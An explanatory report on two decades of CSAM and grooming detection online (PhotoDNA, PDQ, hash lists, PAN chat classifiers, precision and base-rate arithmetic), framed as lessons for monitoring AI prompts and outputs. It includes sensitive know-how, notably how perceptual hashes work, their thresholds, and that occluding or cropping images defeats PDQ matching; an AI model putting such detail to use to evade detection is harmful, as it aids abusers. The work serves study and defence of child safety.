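# What two decades of detecting child sexual exploitation online teach about monitoring AI inputs and outputs

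## What detection systems do and how their errors are counted

Since 2009, online platforms have used software to search their services for child sexual abuse material (CSAM), meaning images, video or other depictions of the sexual abuse or exploitation of a child. Some also search for grooming, in which an adult gradually builds trust with a child in order to abuse the child sexually. A company's trust and safety staff do this work. They write the rules against abuse of the service, detect violations and act on them. US companies report what they find to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit whose CyberTipline collects such reports and passes them to police. The CyberTipline received 21.3 million reports in 2025, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, and companies' reports contained 61.8 million files. Just over 300 companies sent reports,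 and five of them accounted for more than three quarters of the total.

AI companies now run similar systems on their own products. In AI monitoring, software checks what users send to a model and what the model produces or does, and escalates some cases to people. Searching for CSAM is a much older practice, and its errors and costs are documented.

### From check to report

Most of these systems follow the same steps. Software checks an item and flags it if it is close enough to something on a list, or if a classifier (a program trained to sort items into kinds) gives it a high enough score. The match threshold is the setting that determines how close or how high is enough. A human reviewer then decides whether the flagged item is prohibited. If it is, the company removes the file or suspends or bans the account, and sometimes also reports the user to the CyberTipline or to police.

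Not all companies run the full chain. A user's complaint goes straight to review without a software check, and some companies report an automatic match without anyone opening the file. For *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem*, Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues (2024) interviewed 66 people from platforms, NCMEC, police forces and elsewhere. One former platform employee described a service where a match with the company's internal list suspended the user from all of its products. Because the penalty was so heavy, an employee had to personally verify each image before the company added it to the list, so the human check came before the flag.

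Review is the step most easily overwhelmed. An NGO employee told Grossman and colleagues about a company that switched on PhotoDNA, Microsoft's tool for matching copies of known images. In 90 minutes it produced so many flags, many of them false, that the company's small moderation team would have needed eight months to review them. The story is second-hand and the company is unnamed, though a platform employee described a similar experience to the interviewers.

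### Where a check can sit

A platform can check a file when a user uploads it, which may slow the upload. It can also check stored files again to find material that was added to the list after the upload. If private messages are end-to-end encrypted, only the sender and recipient can read them, so the platform cannot check them in transit. In the Stanford lecture *Online Child Sexual Exploitation*, Stamos (2026) says WhatsApp instead examines profile and group photos, content that users report, and unencrypted text such as group descriptions. In the European Union, platforms also need an exemption from privacy rules to scan messages voluntarily. NCMEC's *Driving Advocacy with Data & Insights* records a July 2026 announcement that the exemption would return until April 2028 but would not cover certain end-to-end encrypted communications.

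An AI company can also check prompts and any attached files, the model's outputs, and the model's training data. *Position* (Kale, Portnoff and colleagues, 2026), a conference paper on AI-generated CSAM, describes classifiers that providers of closed models run on inputs and outputs, and checks of training data against lists of known material. Checks of training data can produce reports in bulk. More than 1.1 million of NCMEC's reports for 2025 came from Amazon AI Services and concerned possible CSAM in training datasets.

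A provider can check prompts and outputs only while people use the model through the provider's own systems. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (Mai, Heine and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, cannot see how people use them after the download. The developers have only indirect evidence, such as download counts, and much of it is easy to falsify.

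### Known and novel material

Known material consists of files that a trained reviewer has confirmed as CSAM and whose fingerprints are on a shared list. A fingerprint, or hash, is a short code that software computes from a file. A cryptographic hash matches only exact copies, because any change to the file, even resizing, yields a different code. A perceptual hash changes little when an image is resized or recompressed, so it also matches near copies, but it occasionally matches unrelated images. With either kind, the company compares codes and doesn't need to hold the original picture.

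NCMEC's analysts review a file at least three times before adding its hash to the list that NCMEC shares with companies. At the end of 2025 the list held more than 12.1 million hashes, and 78 companies had chosen to use it. The list works because people circulate the same files repeatedly. Only 48% of the 29.4 million images and 28% of the 26.3 million videos in companies' 2025 reports were unique. These percentages do not measure how much unlisted material is in circulation, because companies that search with a list will mostly find what is on it.

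Novel material is any material not yet on a list of known hashes, whether newly recorded or generated by AI. Stamos (2026), in *How do Tech Companies Work & the Basics of Trust and Safety Design*, another lecture from the same course, notes that hash matching cannot detect AI-generated material because it has no known hash. That is true only until someone reviews a generated image and adds it to the list, after which it is as easy to match as any other. But a generator can make a different image every time, and the list would then always be out of date.

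To find novel material, a company needs a classifier, a user's complaint or an investigator. Classifying is much harder than matching. Matching software only has to determine whether a file is the same picture as one that people have already judged to be CSAM, while a classifier has to assess a file that nobody has judged. US law, for instance, covers the "lascivious exhibition" of a child's body. Grossman and colleagues describe two similar photos of a baby in a bathtub, one innocent and the other apparently composed to arouse a viewer sexually. Trained moderators find this distinction difficult, and a classifier has to make it from the image alone.

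### Why CSAM is an unusual target

Stamos says child sexual exploitation differs from other kinds of online abuse because "Everyone agrees it's bad". A company can rely on local law, the subject is not politically complicated, and there is a "massive incentive to over-enforce". Legal agreement is wide but incomplete. The tenth edition of *Child Sexual Abuse Material*, a worldwide review of legislation by the International Centre for Missing and Exploited Children (ICMEC), found that only 10 countries had no law on CSAM and another 28 had some law but did not make simple possession a crime. According to a notice of that edition at the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, ICMEC judges the laws of 138 countries sufficient, up from 27 in its first review almost eighteen years earlier.

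The agreement covers only the core cases. National laws differ on others, above all on depictions of children who do not exist. According to Mai and colleagues, the prohibition in England and Wales extends to cartoons and other non-realistic images. The US Supreme Court, however, held in 2002 that purely synthetic imagery is protected speech unless it is obscene or shows an actual, identifiable child. Companies often avoid such questions by banning more than the law does. According to Stamos, many public platforms ban all photos of nude children because it is so hard to determine whether a photo is "lascivious".

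CSAM is also unusual in that hardly anyone may legally hold examples of it. Kale and colleagues tabulate who may do what, based mainly on American law. Members of the public may have neither the images nor their hashes. AI developers may have the hashes but, apart from narrow exceptions, may not access the images or train on them. Hotlines such as NCMEC may hold CSAM and train detectors on it but may not generate it, so they cannot directly test whether an AI model can produce it. Only police may do all of these things, and they might lack the money or technical skill.

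Independent testing is harder as a result. There is no standard collection of CSAM on which to compare detectors, and no public benchmark. Mai and colleagues find no exemption in US law for good-faith testing of AI systems. In England and Wales, a 2026 act lets the government authorise approved organisations to test, but the scheme is not yet operating. Researchers without such authorisation use harmless stand-ins. In *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, Cretu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) studied whether filtering a model's training data stops it from combining two concepts, using pictures of children wearing glasses in place of CSAM. Such an experiment can show that a defence fails on the stand-in, but it remains an assumption that the result carries over to CSAM, and the people best placed to check are mostly not allowed to. Work on other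 dangers is not restricted in this way. Developers may lawfully write examples of AI-generated malware and train on them, and Kale and colleagues note that leading labs do so.

### The duty to report in the United States

Section 2258A of title 18 of the US Code requires providers to report apparent CSAM to the CyberTipline "as soon as reasonably possible after obtaining actual knowledge" of it. The REPORT Act of May 2024 added child sex trafficking and the enticement of children to what providers must report. It also raised the fines for a first knowing and wilful failure to report, which Counsel Stack's *Reporting requirements of providers* gives as up to $850,000 for a provider with at least 100 million monthly users and $600,000 for a smaller one. The section lets providers decide what to include in a report, which affects the quality of what police receive. It does not require anyone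 to search for CSAM, and subsection (f), in the U.S. Code (2022), expressly disclaims any requirement to monitor users. Grossman and colleagues trace this to the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which prohibits unreasonable searches by the government. If Congress ordered companies to search, the companies would be acting as government agents, their searches without a warrant would generally be unconstitutional, and courts could throw out the evidence. Detection in the US therefore depends on companies choosing to search, and how much they choose to do varies widely. In 2023 Facebook sent 17.8 million reports and Apple sent 267, a gap that may have more to do with effort than with how much CSAM each company's services carried.

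### Counting the errors

A check can miss a prohibited item or flag an innocent one. Recall is the share of prohibited items that the system flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of innocent items that it flags. Loosening the match threshold raises both, so a company usually has to accept more false alarms to miss fewer prohibited items.

Neither figure tells a reviewer how far to trust a flag. For that one needs precision, the share of flagged items that really are prohibited, and precision depends on a third quantity, the base rate: the share of all checked items that really belong to the prohibited kind. The correct flags are the base rate times the recall, as a share of everything checked. The wrong flags are the innocent share, 1 − base rate, times the false-positive rate. Hence

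precision = (base rate × recall) / (base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate)

Suppose a company checks 1,000,000 items, of which 100 are prohibited, using a system with a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The system flags 90 of the prohibited items and about 1,000 of the 999,900 innocent ones. Its precision, the share of flagged items that are prohibited, is 90 out of roughly 1,090, or about 8%.

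The table changes one number at a time.

| 1,000,000 items checked | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 prohibited, recall 90%, false-positive rate 0.1% | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |
| Same, with recall of 100% | 100 | 1,000 | 9% |
| Same as first row, with false-positive rate of 0.01% | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| Same as first row, with false-positive rate of 0.001% | 90 | 10 | 90% |
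| Same as first row, with 10,000 prohibited | 9,000 | 990 | 90% |

The proportion of flags that are wrong depends mainly on how the false-positive rate compares with the base rate. When one item in ten thousand is prohibited, a system that wrongly flags one innocent item in a thousand will mostly flag innocent items, even if it catches every prohibited one. As the last row shows, a detector that is nearly useless on everybody's holiday photos may be quite good on files from accounts already under suspicion, where the base rate is far higher.

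The same arithmetic applies to human review. In the first row, 8% of the items sent to reviewers are prohibited, a base rate more than 800 times that of the original million. Suppose reviewers recognise 95% of the prohibited items and wrongly judge 2% of the innocent ones to be prohibited. They then correctly confirm about 86 items and wrongly confirm about 20, which raises precision from 8% to about 81%. To do this, they have to look at about 1,000 innocent users' files, and they miss a few prohibited items that the detector had flagged.

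Two other common figures can mislead. Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, is 99.9% in the first row, but a system that never flagged anything would score 99.99%. "Prevalence" often means the base rate, but Stamos defines it as missed items divided by all items, which here gives 10 in a million instead of 100.

Precision is the easiest of these measures to obtain, because reviewers already look at the flagged items. Recall is far harder to obtain. In the first row, the system missed 10 items among the roughly 999,000 it did not flag, so someone sampling those at random would have to check about 100,000 for each miss. The alternative is to use a test collection with known answers, but very few organisations may lawfully hold one for CSAM. Outsiders can measure the false-positive rate more easily, since anyone may collect innocent images, but they still need the company to give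 them access to its detector.

The same arithmetic applies whatever a company is looking for, such as requests to build a weapon among a million prompts. The rest of the practice depends on particular conditions: people trade the same files repeatedly, nearly every country prohibits the material, and a clearinghouse receives the reports. A language model writes a new answer each time, and the same question about a virus may come from a student or an attacker. Which parts of this practice, then, work for monitoring an AI model?

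## 2009 to 2020: matching copies of known images

Matching copies of known images is the oldest method of detecting child sexual exploitation online. Companies and police first tried it with cryptographic hashes such as MD5 and SHA-1, which match only exact copies. This mostly failed because many services resize every picture users post, so a copy of a confirmed image rarely kept the same hash for long. Microsoft's *Tackling Proliferation of Child Abuse Material with PhotoDNA* (2013) describes matches by these methods as "extremely rare", even between images that looked the same.

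### Choosing an easier problem

In 2003 US Attorney General John Ashcroft asked the large technology firms for a way to get CSAM off their networks, and they formed the Technology Coalition. Much of the public account of the next five years comes from Hany Farid, a computer scientist then at Dartmouth College who later developed PhotoDNA with Microsoft. Farid (2019), in *Fostering a Healthier Internet to Protect Consumers*, told a congressional committee that the companies "did nothing" between 2003 and 2008. The companies would presumably give a different account, since Microsoft says its work with police and child advocates began in 2003.

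Part of the trouble was that the companies wanted software that could look at any picture and decide whether it showed a child, whether the child was underage and whether the content was sexual. Farid thought they were right that nobody could do this in 2008. In *Safeguarding Podcast*, Fairbrother read him the early requirements. The software had to analyse an image in under two milliseconds, wrongly flag no more than one in 50 billion and correctly classify at least 99%, all without extracting or sharing any identifiable image content. Farid agreed that these terms were "set up to fail".

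At a meeting that year, the head of NCMEC, Ernie Allen, mentioned that the centre held millions of images that its staff had already confirmed, and that the same ones kept circulating for years, even decades. Farid then proposed looking only for copies of those images, which left the hard judgements about age and content to people. The idea was to "go after the things you have seen before", he said in *Facebook chooses Farid's photo-recognition tool*, a 2011 article in the student newspaper The Dartmouth.

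Matching only known images meant missing new material, including recordings of ongoing abuse. In *Lessons learned from two decades of combatting CSAM*, Farid says the choice reflected what was best for victims, technically feasible and acceptable to companies. Stopping copies helped victims because they suffer from the continued sharing of old images. Farid also told Fairbrother that the restriction was less of a drawback than expected. People who trade in this material tend to have hundreds or thousands of files, so a match on one can get police a warrant to search the rest, which may include files that aren't on any list.

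When Microsoft (2009) announced that it was donating PhotoDNA to NCMEC, it limited the first list of images to match to the worst known images of prepubescent children. This meant no one had to estimate whether a teenager was 17 or 18, and nobody was likely to defend the images as lawful speech.

### How PhotoDNA compares images

Microsoft has described PhotoDNA only in outline. Steinebach (2024), in *Robustness and Collision-Resistance of PhotoDNA*, pieced together the probable steps from the developers' papers and a Microsoft presentation:

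1. The software converts the image to greyscale and shrinks it to 26 by 26 pixels.
2. It divides the small image into 36 overlapping square cells, six across and six down.
3. For each cell it computes four numbers, which measure how strongly the brightness rises and falls from side to side and from top to bottom. Each number lies between 0 and 255.
4. The resulting 144 numbers are the fingerprint. To compare two fingerprints, the software usually subtracts them number by number, squares the differences, adds them up and takes the square root. This is the ordinary straight-line (Euclidean) distance, extended to 144 dimensions.
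5. If the distance is below the match threshold, the software reports a match.

Recompressing or resizing a picture mostly alters fine detail, which the first step averages away. The broad pattern of light and dark remains, so the fingerprint hardly changes.

An invented example with four-number fingerprints shows what the threshold does. Suppose a confirmed image on the list has the fingerprint (40, 120, 200, 80) and a resaved copy has (42, 118, 201, 80). The differences are 2, 2, 1 and 0, their squares add up to 9, and the distance is 3.

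| Image checked | Fingerprint | Distance from the listed image | Flag at threshold 10? | Flag at threshold 40? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resaved copy | 42, 118, 201, 80 | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Heavily edited copy | 52, 104, 200, 101 | 29 | No (missed) | Yes |
| Innocent photo with similar light and dark areas | 55, 130, 170, 80 | 35 | No | Yes (wrong) |
| Innocent photo, quite different | 200, 30, 90, 160 | 228 | No | No |

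The strict threshold misses a copy, and the loose one flags an innocent picture. A threshold of 32 would classify all four rows correctly, but only because the table is so small. Among billions of photos, some innocent ones will be closer to a listed image than some edited copies are, so no threshold will separate all the copies from all the innocent photos.

In *Announcing the CSAM Scanning Tool, Free for All Cloudflare Customers*, Paine and Graham-Cumming changed the colours of a photo and added a border and random noise. The distance between the altered photo and the original was 4,913, while two unrelated photos were 713,061 apart, on a scale that runs to about 5 million. Paine and Graham-Cumming work at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for millions of websites, and they found that customers wanted very different thresholds. A bank would want a strict threshold, while a social network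 with its own reviewers might want a loose one and no automatic blocking. A new forum for parents might also want a loose threshold, but with every match blocked at once, because it would have nobody to review matches and a lot to lose.

### Who makes the lists, and what a wrong entry does

Matching software needs a list of known images to match against. Farid recalls testing PhotoDNA with 12 signatures. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British nonprofit hotline that assesses reports of CSAM and gets it taken down, began its own list in 2015. IWF (2015) announced just under 19,000 hashes, all of images in the most serious of its three categories and all from a national police database. Facebook, Google, Microsoft, Twitter and Yahoo tried the list for seven weeks before other IWF members could apply for it. Members had to pass vetting and sign a licence. By December 2019 the list had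 grown to 420,000 hashes, and IWF began sharing them through NCMEC's platform, as IWF's *Landmark data sharing agreement to help safeguard victims of sexual abuse imagery* (2019) describes. The platform then held over 3.5 million hashes.

According to Farid, the images on the first PhotoDNA list had already been through three human reviews, the minimum that NCMEC still applies. *Gold Standard or Gold-Plated?* (Rottier, van Eeten and Zannettou, 2026) reports interviews with 14 experts at seven organisations, some of which use two reviewers or call in a third only for ambiguous files. For the same study, three expert reviewers from the Dutch police classified 2,031 images and videos. Adding the third reviewer revealed disagreement in 8% of cases. Reviewers agreed more when they could see each other's earlier votes, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.893, compared with 0.670 when they voted blind (0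 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement). Some of that increase may be because reviewers deferred to the earlier votes. Their main difficulties included judging age and classifying pictures that were not explicit in themselves but came from a series they recognised.

If reviewers add an innocent picture to the list by mistake, every service that uses the list will flag every copy of it, even though the matching software is working correctly. A reviewer at the company may catch the error, but some companies send matches to NCMEC without looking at them. Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, points out in its *Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (2022) that the laws against possessing child sexual abuse images also make it hard for outsiders to find a wrong entry.

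About fourteen years after companies began matching, NCMEC paid for an audit of its own list, the first of its kind. Nine moderators at the outsourcing company Concentrix (2024) compared all 538,922 images and videos then on the list with the federal definition, reviewing each file twice. They flagged 59 files: 50 did not meet the definition, five were cartoons, two would not play, and in two the moderators could not tell whether the person was a child. NCMEC removed all 59 within five business days. The error rate was very low, about one in 9,000, but the moderators knew that every file had already passed NCMEC's review, and the Dutch experiment suggests that knowing an earlier verdict makes people more likely to agree with it.

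### From Microsoft to the rest of the industry

Microsoft first used PhotoDNA on its Bing search engine, its SkyDrive storage service and Hotmail. In May 2011 Facebook became, according to Microsoft, the first outside service to join. iTnews' *Facebook deploys PhotoDNA to scan for child abuse material* quotes a Facebook lawyer who expected to check 200 to 300 million photos a day. The lists of image signatures were still tiny. Microsoft had searched SkyDrive for 4,000 signatures and removed 1,000 images in about three months.

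Twitter followed in 2014. In March 2015 Microsoft announced a cloud version of PhotoDNA, which companies could use without running the software on their own machines. More than 100 companies had adopted the tool by that December, according to Microsoft (2015). Cloudflare offered free scanning to all its customers at the end of 2019. Paine and Graham-Cumming argued that until then a company had to be big to get the tools, even though small companies increasingly needed them to grow.

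As adoption of PhotoDNA grew, reports rose from 1 million in 2014 to 10 million in 2017. Farid told Congress that PhotoDNA accounted for more than 95% of the nearly 18 million reports made in 2018. In 2011, he had warned that the government was already receiving more reports than it could investigate, and that PhotoDNA would probably bring in far more.

Matching tools for video came later than those for photos. Engineers at YouTube built CSAI Match in 2014, and Microsoft released a video version of PhotoDNA in 2018. Microsoft's *How PhotoDNA for Video is being used to fight online child exploitation* (2018) records that the number of suspected videos reported to the CyberTipline rose from 312,000 in 2015 to 3.5 million in 2017. The software picks out key frames and fingerprints each one as if it were a photo, and one matching frame is enough to flag the video. With the tool, IWF analysts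 often needed only a minute or two to find the illegal part of an otherwise innocuous film, a task that had sometimes taken hours. But companies used different video hashes, so one company's list was of little use to another. The Tech Coalition, formerly the Technology Coalition, started a project to bridge the systems only in March 2022, according to its *Building bridges between hash systems to combat CSAM*.

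In August 2019 Facebook, now Meta, published the code of two of its own tools: PDQ for images and TMK+PDQF for videos. Davis and Rosen (2019) wrote in *Open-Sourcing Photo- and Video-Matching Technology to Make the Internet Safer* that this would let smaller developers and nonprofits use the tools and help companies exchange hashes more easily. PDQ shrinks the image and breaks it down into 256 wave-like patterns of light and dark, from broad to fine. It writes a 1 for each pattern that is stronger than the median and a 0 for each of the others, which produces a 256-bit hash. The distance between two hashes is the number of places in which they differ. Two random hashes differ in about 128 places, and Facebook recommended treating a difference of 30 or less as a match.

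Within four months, Australian police had tested PDQ on real case files. Dalins, Wilson and Boudry (*PDQ & TMK + PDQF*, 2019) took 225,887 images that police had confirmed as CSAM in ten investigations, altered them in several ways and measured how much each fingerprint changed. When they converted images to another file format, 99.96% stayed within the recommended threshold for a match, and almost 95% of the fingerprints did not change. PDQ did much worse when an edit covered or removed part of the picture. In one such test, which they call extreme, just over half of the copies fell outside that threshold. They concluded that PDQ is robust to ordinary handling of files but not to deliberate attempts to defeat it.

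### The accuracy claims

Outsiders could not have run such a test on PhotoDNA when Facebook adopted it. The public instead got figures from Farid, which iTnews reported in May 2011. He said PhotoDNA took four milliseconds per image and detected 99.7% of matches in tests. He put its false-positive rate between one in two billion and one in ten billion, and said it had not misidentified any of the two billion MSN images that Microsoft had scanned. The Dartmouth reported his count of scanned images as one billion that same month.

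ITU's *PhotoDNA*, an undated note about ICMEC's work to distribute the tool, gives another figure, one in ten billion. In his 2019 testimony, Farid gave an "expected error rate" of about one in 50 billion. Steinebach mentions an NCMEC study that claimed less than one in a trillion, and suspects that the study mixed measurement with mathematical assumptions. All these numbers come from PhotoDNA's developers or from organisations that promote or use it, and the highest is 500 times the lowest.

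None of the statements gives the test images, the match threshold or the length of the list, which makes it harder to choose between them. They also don't make clear whether the rate is per image or per comparison. At a rate of one in ten billion per image, a service that checks 250 million photos a day would get one false match every 40 days. If the rate is per comparison, each photo has as many chances of a false match as there are entries on the list. The same service would then get about 250 false matches a day with a list of 10,000 entries, and about 87,500 with the 3.5 million that NCMEC's platform held in 2019.

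The MSN result suggests that the error rate is per image. If one error in ten billion were the rate per comparison, checking two billion images against even 4,000 signatures would have meant eight trillion comparisons and about 800 false matches. But a per-image rate depends on the length of the list, so a rate measured with a few thousand signatures is a poor guide to the rate with millions.

Finding no errors in two billion images also cannot establish an error rate of one in ten billion. When a test of *n* items finds no errors, the true rate could still, with 95% confidence, be as high as about 3/*n*, which here is roughly one in 670 million. This is still an excellent result if Microsoft's staff checked every match, but the rate is about fifteen times higher than one in ten billion, the best figure quoted beside it.

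The number that became standard, one in 50 billion, appears in Fairbrother's account of the requirements from before PhotoDNA existed, and then in Farid's testimony as the tool's expected performance. PhotoDNA may have met its target exactly, a design goal may have come to be reported as a result over the years, or Fairbrother, who spoke after the testimony, may have attached the later number to the earlier story. In *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel traced the figure to a 2019 document by Farid that explains no method, and their own tests cast doubt on the figure. By 2023 the European Commission was telling the European Parliament that the rate was no more than one in 50 billion "based on testing", but Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel know of no independent and rigorous evaluation that had confirmed it.

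A calculated false-match rate can be badly wrong, even if the arithmetic is right, when its assumptions don't hold for real photographs. If each of PDQ's 256 digits were an independent coin toss, two unrelated images would match at a threshold of 30 less than once in a trillion trillion trillion comparisons. But many photographs share features such as a face in the middle or a bright sky at the top, and Dalins and colleagues found that some digits were more often 0 or more often 1, especially within the CSAM collection. Only a test on a large number of real pictures can show how much this changes the rate.

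### Why Microsoft kept the algorithm secret

Farid told The Dartmouth that Microsoft kept the technology "as confidential as possible" so that criminals could not find a way around it. The software was free, but users had to sign a licence that largely limited it to organisations dealing directly with CSAM.

There is a good argument for keeping the matching software secret. Designers build perceptual hashes to withstand ordinary changes to a file, such as compression, but Steinebach stresses that this is different from security against someone trying to defeat the system. An offender with a copy of the software could check in private whether an altered file still matched. Ofcom notes that many of the attacks researchers have demonstrated require either the hash function or something from the hash list, and that keeping both secret would prevent them.

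Because the tool was secret, almost nobody outside could examine it. Steinebach writes that users carried out most of the evaluations and did not publish them. He knows of no official match threshold. Ofcom calls this a conundrum because secrecy protects best against deliberate attack, while public scrutiny could reduce accidental errors and make people more willing to accept the scanning. Secrecy also made it harder to change tools. Nobody knows how to convert a list of fingerprints from one algorithm to another, so switching means hashing the original files again, and few organisations are allowed to keep those files.

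The argument for secrecy does not apply to everything Microsoft left unpublished. Microsoft could have stated how many images it tested, how long the list was and how many false matches its staff found without revealing how the fingerprint works. Publishing the threshold is harder to justify, because it would tell an offender how much an image must change to avoid a match. Facebook accepted that risk with PDQ when it published both the algorithm and a recommended threshold.

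Working versions of PhotoDNA leaked, and outside researchers have used them to run their own tests, although Microsoft has still not published the algorithm.

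## 2012 to 2025: detecting grooming in conversations

Matching works for images because offenders share the same files repeatedly, but an offender who grooms children writes new messages to each child. A fingerprint of one confirmed conversation would therefore match no other. A list of its individual messages would match millions of innocent chats, because most of the messages are the kind that friends send each other every day, such as a compliment, a question about school or a complaint about parents.

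Evidence of grooming lies in how a conversation develops. *Toward Integrated Solutions* (An, Silva and colleagues, 2025), a review of grooming research, describes a staged process in which the offender forms a relationship, manipulates the child's emotions, tests boundaries and then escalates. The early stages look like friendship to anyone who neither knows who is talking nor follows the exchange over time. Age matters as much as wording, because two adults may lawfully say things to each other that an adult may not say to a child, but offenders often pretend to be younger than they are. Images are easier in this respect. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2022), written in support of a proposed EU law on detection, points out that sharing CSAM is illegal whatever the context, so software does not have to analyse the context.

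### The PAN competition of 2012

PAN, a series of competitions in the forensic analysis of text, gave researchers their first large common test. PAN's *Sexual Predator Identification 2012* (2012) describes the two tasks. Teams received chat logs and had to identify the predators among all the users, then the lines in the predators' conversations that were most distinctive of their behaviour. PAN asked teams not to use search engines, because the chats were already public.

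The predators' chats came from Perverted-Justice, an American website that made them public. Its adult volunteers posed in chat rooms as children, usually aged 12 to 15, and waited to see whether adults would solicit them. PAN mixed these logs with ordinary chat and with sexual conversations between consenting adults. The conversations between consenting adults made the test harder because a program that looked only for sexual words would have flagged many of them.

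Predators were rare in the data, though probably not as rare as on a real service. The University of Antwerp paper *Conversation Level Constraints on Pedophile Detection in Chat Rooms* reports 66,914 training conversations among 97,671 users, of whom 142, or one in 688, were predators.

PAN scored the teams with an F-measure, which combines precision (P) and recall (R) into one number between 0 and 1:

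F = (1 + β²) × P × R / (β² × P + R)

A β below 1 gives precision more weight than recall, and a β above 1 does the opposite. PAN set β at 0.5 for finding predators, so naming an innocent user lowered a team's score more than missing a predator did. A system with a precision of 98% and a recall of 79% would score 0.935, while one with those figures swapped would score 0.82. PAN set β at 3 for finding lines, which strongly favours recall, presumably because someone who already has a suspect would rather read some useless lines than miss the evidence.

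Sixteen teams entered the first ranking. The winners, Villatoro-Tello and colleagues from two Mexican institutions, scored 0.9346. They first picked out suspicious conversations and then decided which participant was the predator. Five other teams scored above 0.8.

Scores on the second task were much lower. Grozea and Popescu, who ranked seventh in the first task, won with 0.4762, while the winners of the first task scored 0.0002. A system that found 89% of the right lines would score about 0.47 even if only 9% of the lines it flagged were right. The low scores were only partly due to weak software. PAN also gave no guidelines on which posts counted as grooming, so teams partly had to guess what the judges had in mind. The Antwerp team built its own dictionary of expressions from a published account of the stages of grooming.

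The gap between the two tasks matters for human review because if a program identifies a suspect but not the evidence, a moderator has to read the whole conversation, which may be thousands of messages long.

### Decoys and children

A score of 0.93 shows that software could distinguish Perverted-Justice's chats from other chats. It is much weaker evidence that the same software would detect an adult grooming an actual child.

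Chats with decoys are likely to differ from chats with real children. A volunteer posing as a child wants the adult to incriminate himself, and will keep talking when a child might leave, change the subject or get scared. Police officers who pose as children also want evidence, but have to avoid anything a court might call entrapment. The published logs presumably leave out adults who gave up early or moved very slowly, and software most needs to learn from the slow cases.

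Researchers keep using decoy chats because they can get little other data. In several countries, even obtaining logs of sexual chats with minors is illegal outside a criminal investigation.

Two studies from Purdue University did use chats with real victims. For *A Fuzzy Evaluation of Sentence Encoders on Grooming Risk Classification*, Bihani and Rayz (2025) split predators' conversations with victims, police officers and decoys into passages of four messages. Human annotators had marked which of twelve grooming strategies each passage contained, and the number of strategies determined whether its risk was rated moderate, significant or severe. Bihani and Rayz trained language models to predict this rating, with a separate model for each type of chat partner. The table gives F1 scores (the F-measure with β = 1, which weights precision and recall equally) for one of the three types of model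 they tried.

| Predator's chats with | Moderate risk | Significant risk | Severe risk | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police officers | 0.83 | 0.46 | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| Victims | 0.90 | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Decoys | 0.86 | 0.27 | 0.67 | 0.60 |

The models did well on moderate risk but much worse on significant risk, especially in decoy chats. Bihani and Rayz attribute many of the errors to coded and indirect language. About 31% of the words in the decoy chats were outside the model's vocabulary, compared with 21% in the victims' chats.

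In a companion study, *Evaluating Language Models on Grooming Risk Estimation Using Fuzzy Theory*, Bihani, Ringenberg and Rayz (2025) had a model predict a numerical risk score instead of a category. Its errors were by far the largest on severe passages, with a mean squared error of 9.1 for victims' chats, 7.8 for decoys' and 6.6 for police officers'. On moderate passages, the error was less than 2 in every group. When they read the severe passages the model got wrong, they found that many contained no explicit sexual or predatory language.

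The hardest group for the models was decoys in the first study and victims in the second, at least for severe passages. Both studies trained and tested each model within a single group. Neither trained a model on decoys and tested it on victims, which would answer the objection most directly. All the passages came from grooming conversations, so the results give no false-positive rate for innocent chat. But the groups differ enough that a good result on decoys is a poor guarantee of a good result on children, and in both studies the models performed worse once the risk rose above moderate.

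An, Silva and colleagues found that most detection models were trained on English text and may miss grooming in other languages or misclassify ordinary conversation from other cultures.

### Raising the alarm early

PAN's teams could read the chats to the end before deciding. This suits police who have seized a computer, but a platform wants to step in before the child comes to harm. In early detection, software reads a chat message by message, and after each one it either waits or raises an alarm. It can never declare an ongoing chat safe, because the next message may reveal grooming.

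In 2021 Vogt, Leser and Akbik proposed a fairly simple method in which a language model classifies a window of the latest 50 messages as grooming or not, then moves forward and classifies again. The system raises an alarm if the model classifies enough of the last ten windows as grooming. In the training data, every part of a grooming chat is labelled "grooming", even parts where the two people discuss homework, so the model learns to treat some harmless talk as dangerous.

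An, Ryu and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Early Detection of Sexual Predators via Turn-level Optimization*, used labels for individual messages instead. Their method has three steps:

1. Earlier researchers had labelled each message in a set of grooming chats as an exchange of personal information, grooming, an approach towards physical contact, or none of these. An, Ryu and colleagues count only grooming and approach as risky, because people exchange personal information in ordinary chats too.
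2. They train a language model to predict whether the latest message is risky, given up to 50 earlier ones.
3. They then adjust the model by reinforcement learning, in which software makes choices and receives rewards or penalties. An alarm at a risky message earns a reward that shrinks with every message that has gone by. An alarm at a harmless message costs the same amount. Silence to the end of an ordinary chat earns 1 point, and silence to the end of a grooming chat costs 1.

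The test set held 69 grooming chats and 11,733 ordinary ones. An, Ryu and colleagues report a precision of 47.5% and a recall of 98.3%, compared with 4.7% and 100% for the best version of the 2021 method. These percentages depend on an unusual rule that counts an alarm in a grooming chat as correct only if it comes at a risky message. The underlying counts are easier to interpret, and can be worked out from the reported results.

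| | 2021 method | Message labels only (steps 1 and 2) | With reinforcement learning (all steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grooming chats flagged, of 69 | 69 | 69 | 68 |
| Of these, flagged at a risky message | 15 | 22 | 59 |
| Ordinary chats flagged, of 11,733 | 252 | 40 | 56 |

Most of the improvement in telling grooming from ordinary chat came from the labels for individual messages. Reinforcement learning improved the timing but made classification slightly worse, with one more missed case and 16 more false alarms.

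An alarm before the first risky message may be useful to a company that only wants to watch an account more closely, but a moderator sent to read the chat will find nothing to act on. Such an alarm also suggests that the software was right for the wrong reason, perhaps because it had picked up some quirk of how these particular chats begin. The new method raised the alarm early, on average within the first fifth of the conversation. Since the grooming chats averaged 2,050 messages, that could still mean after about 400 messages.

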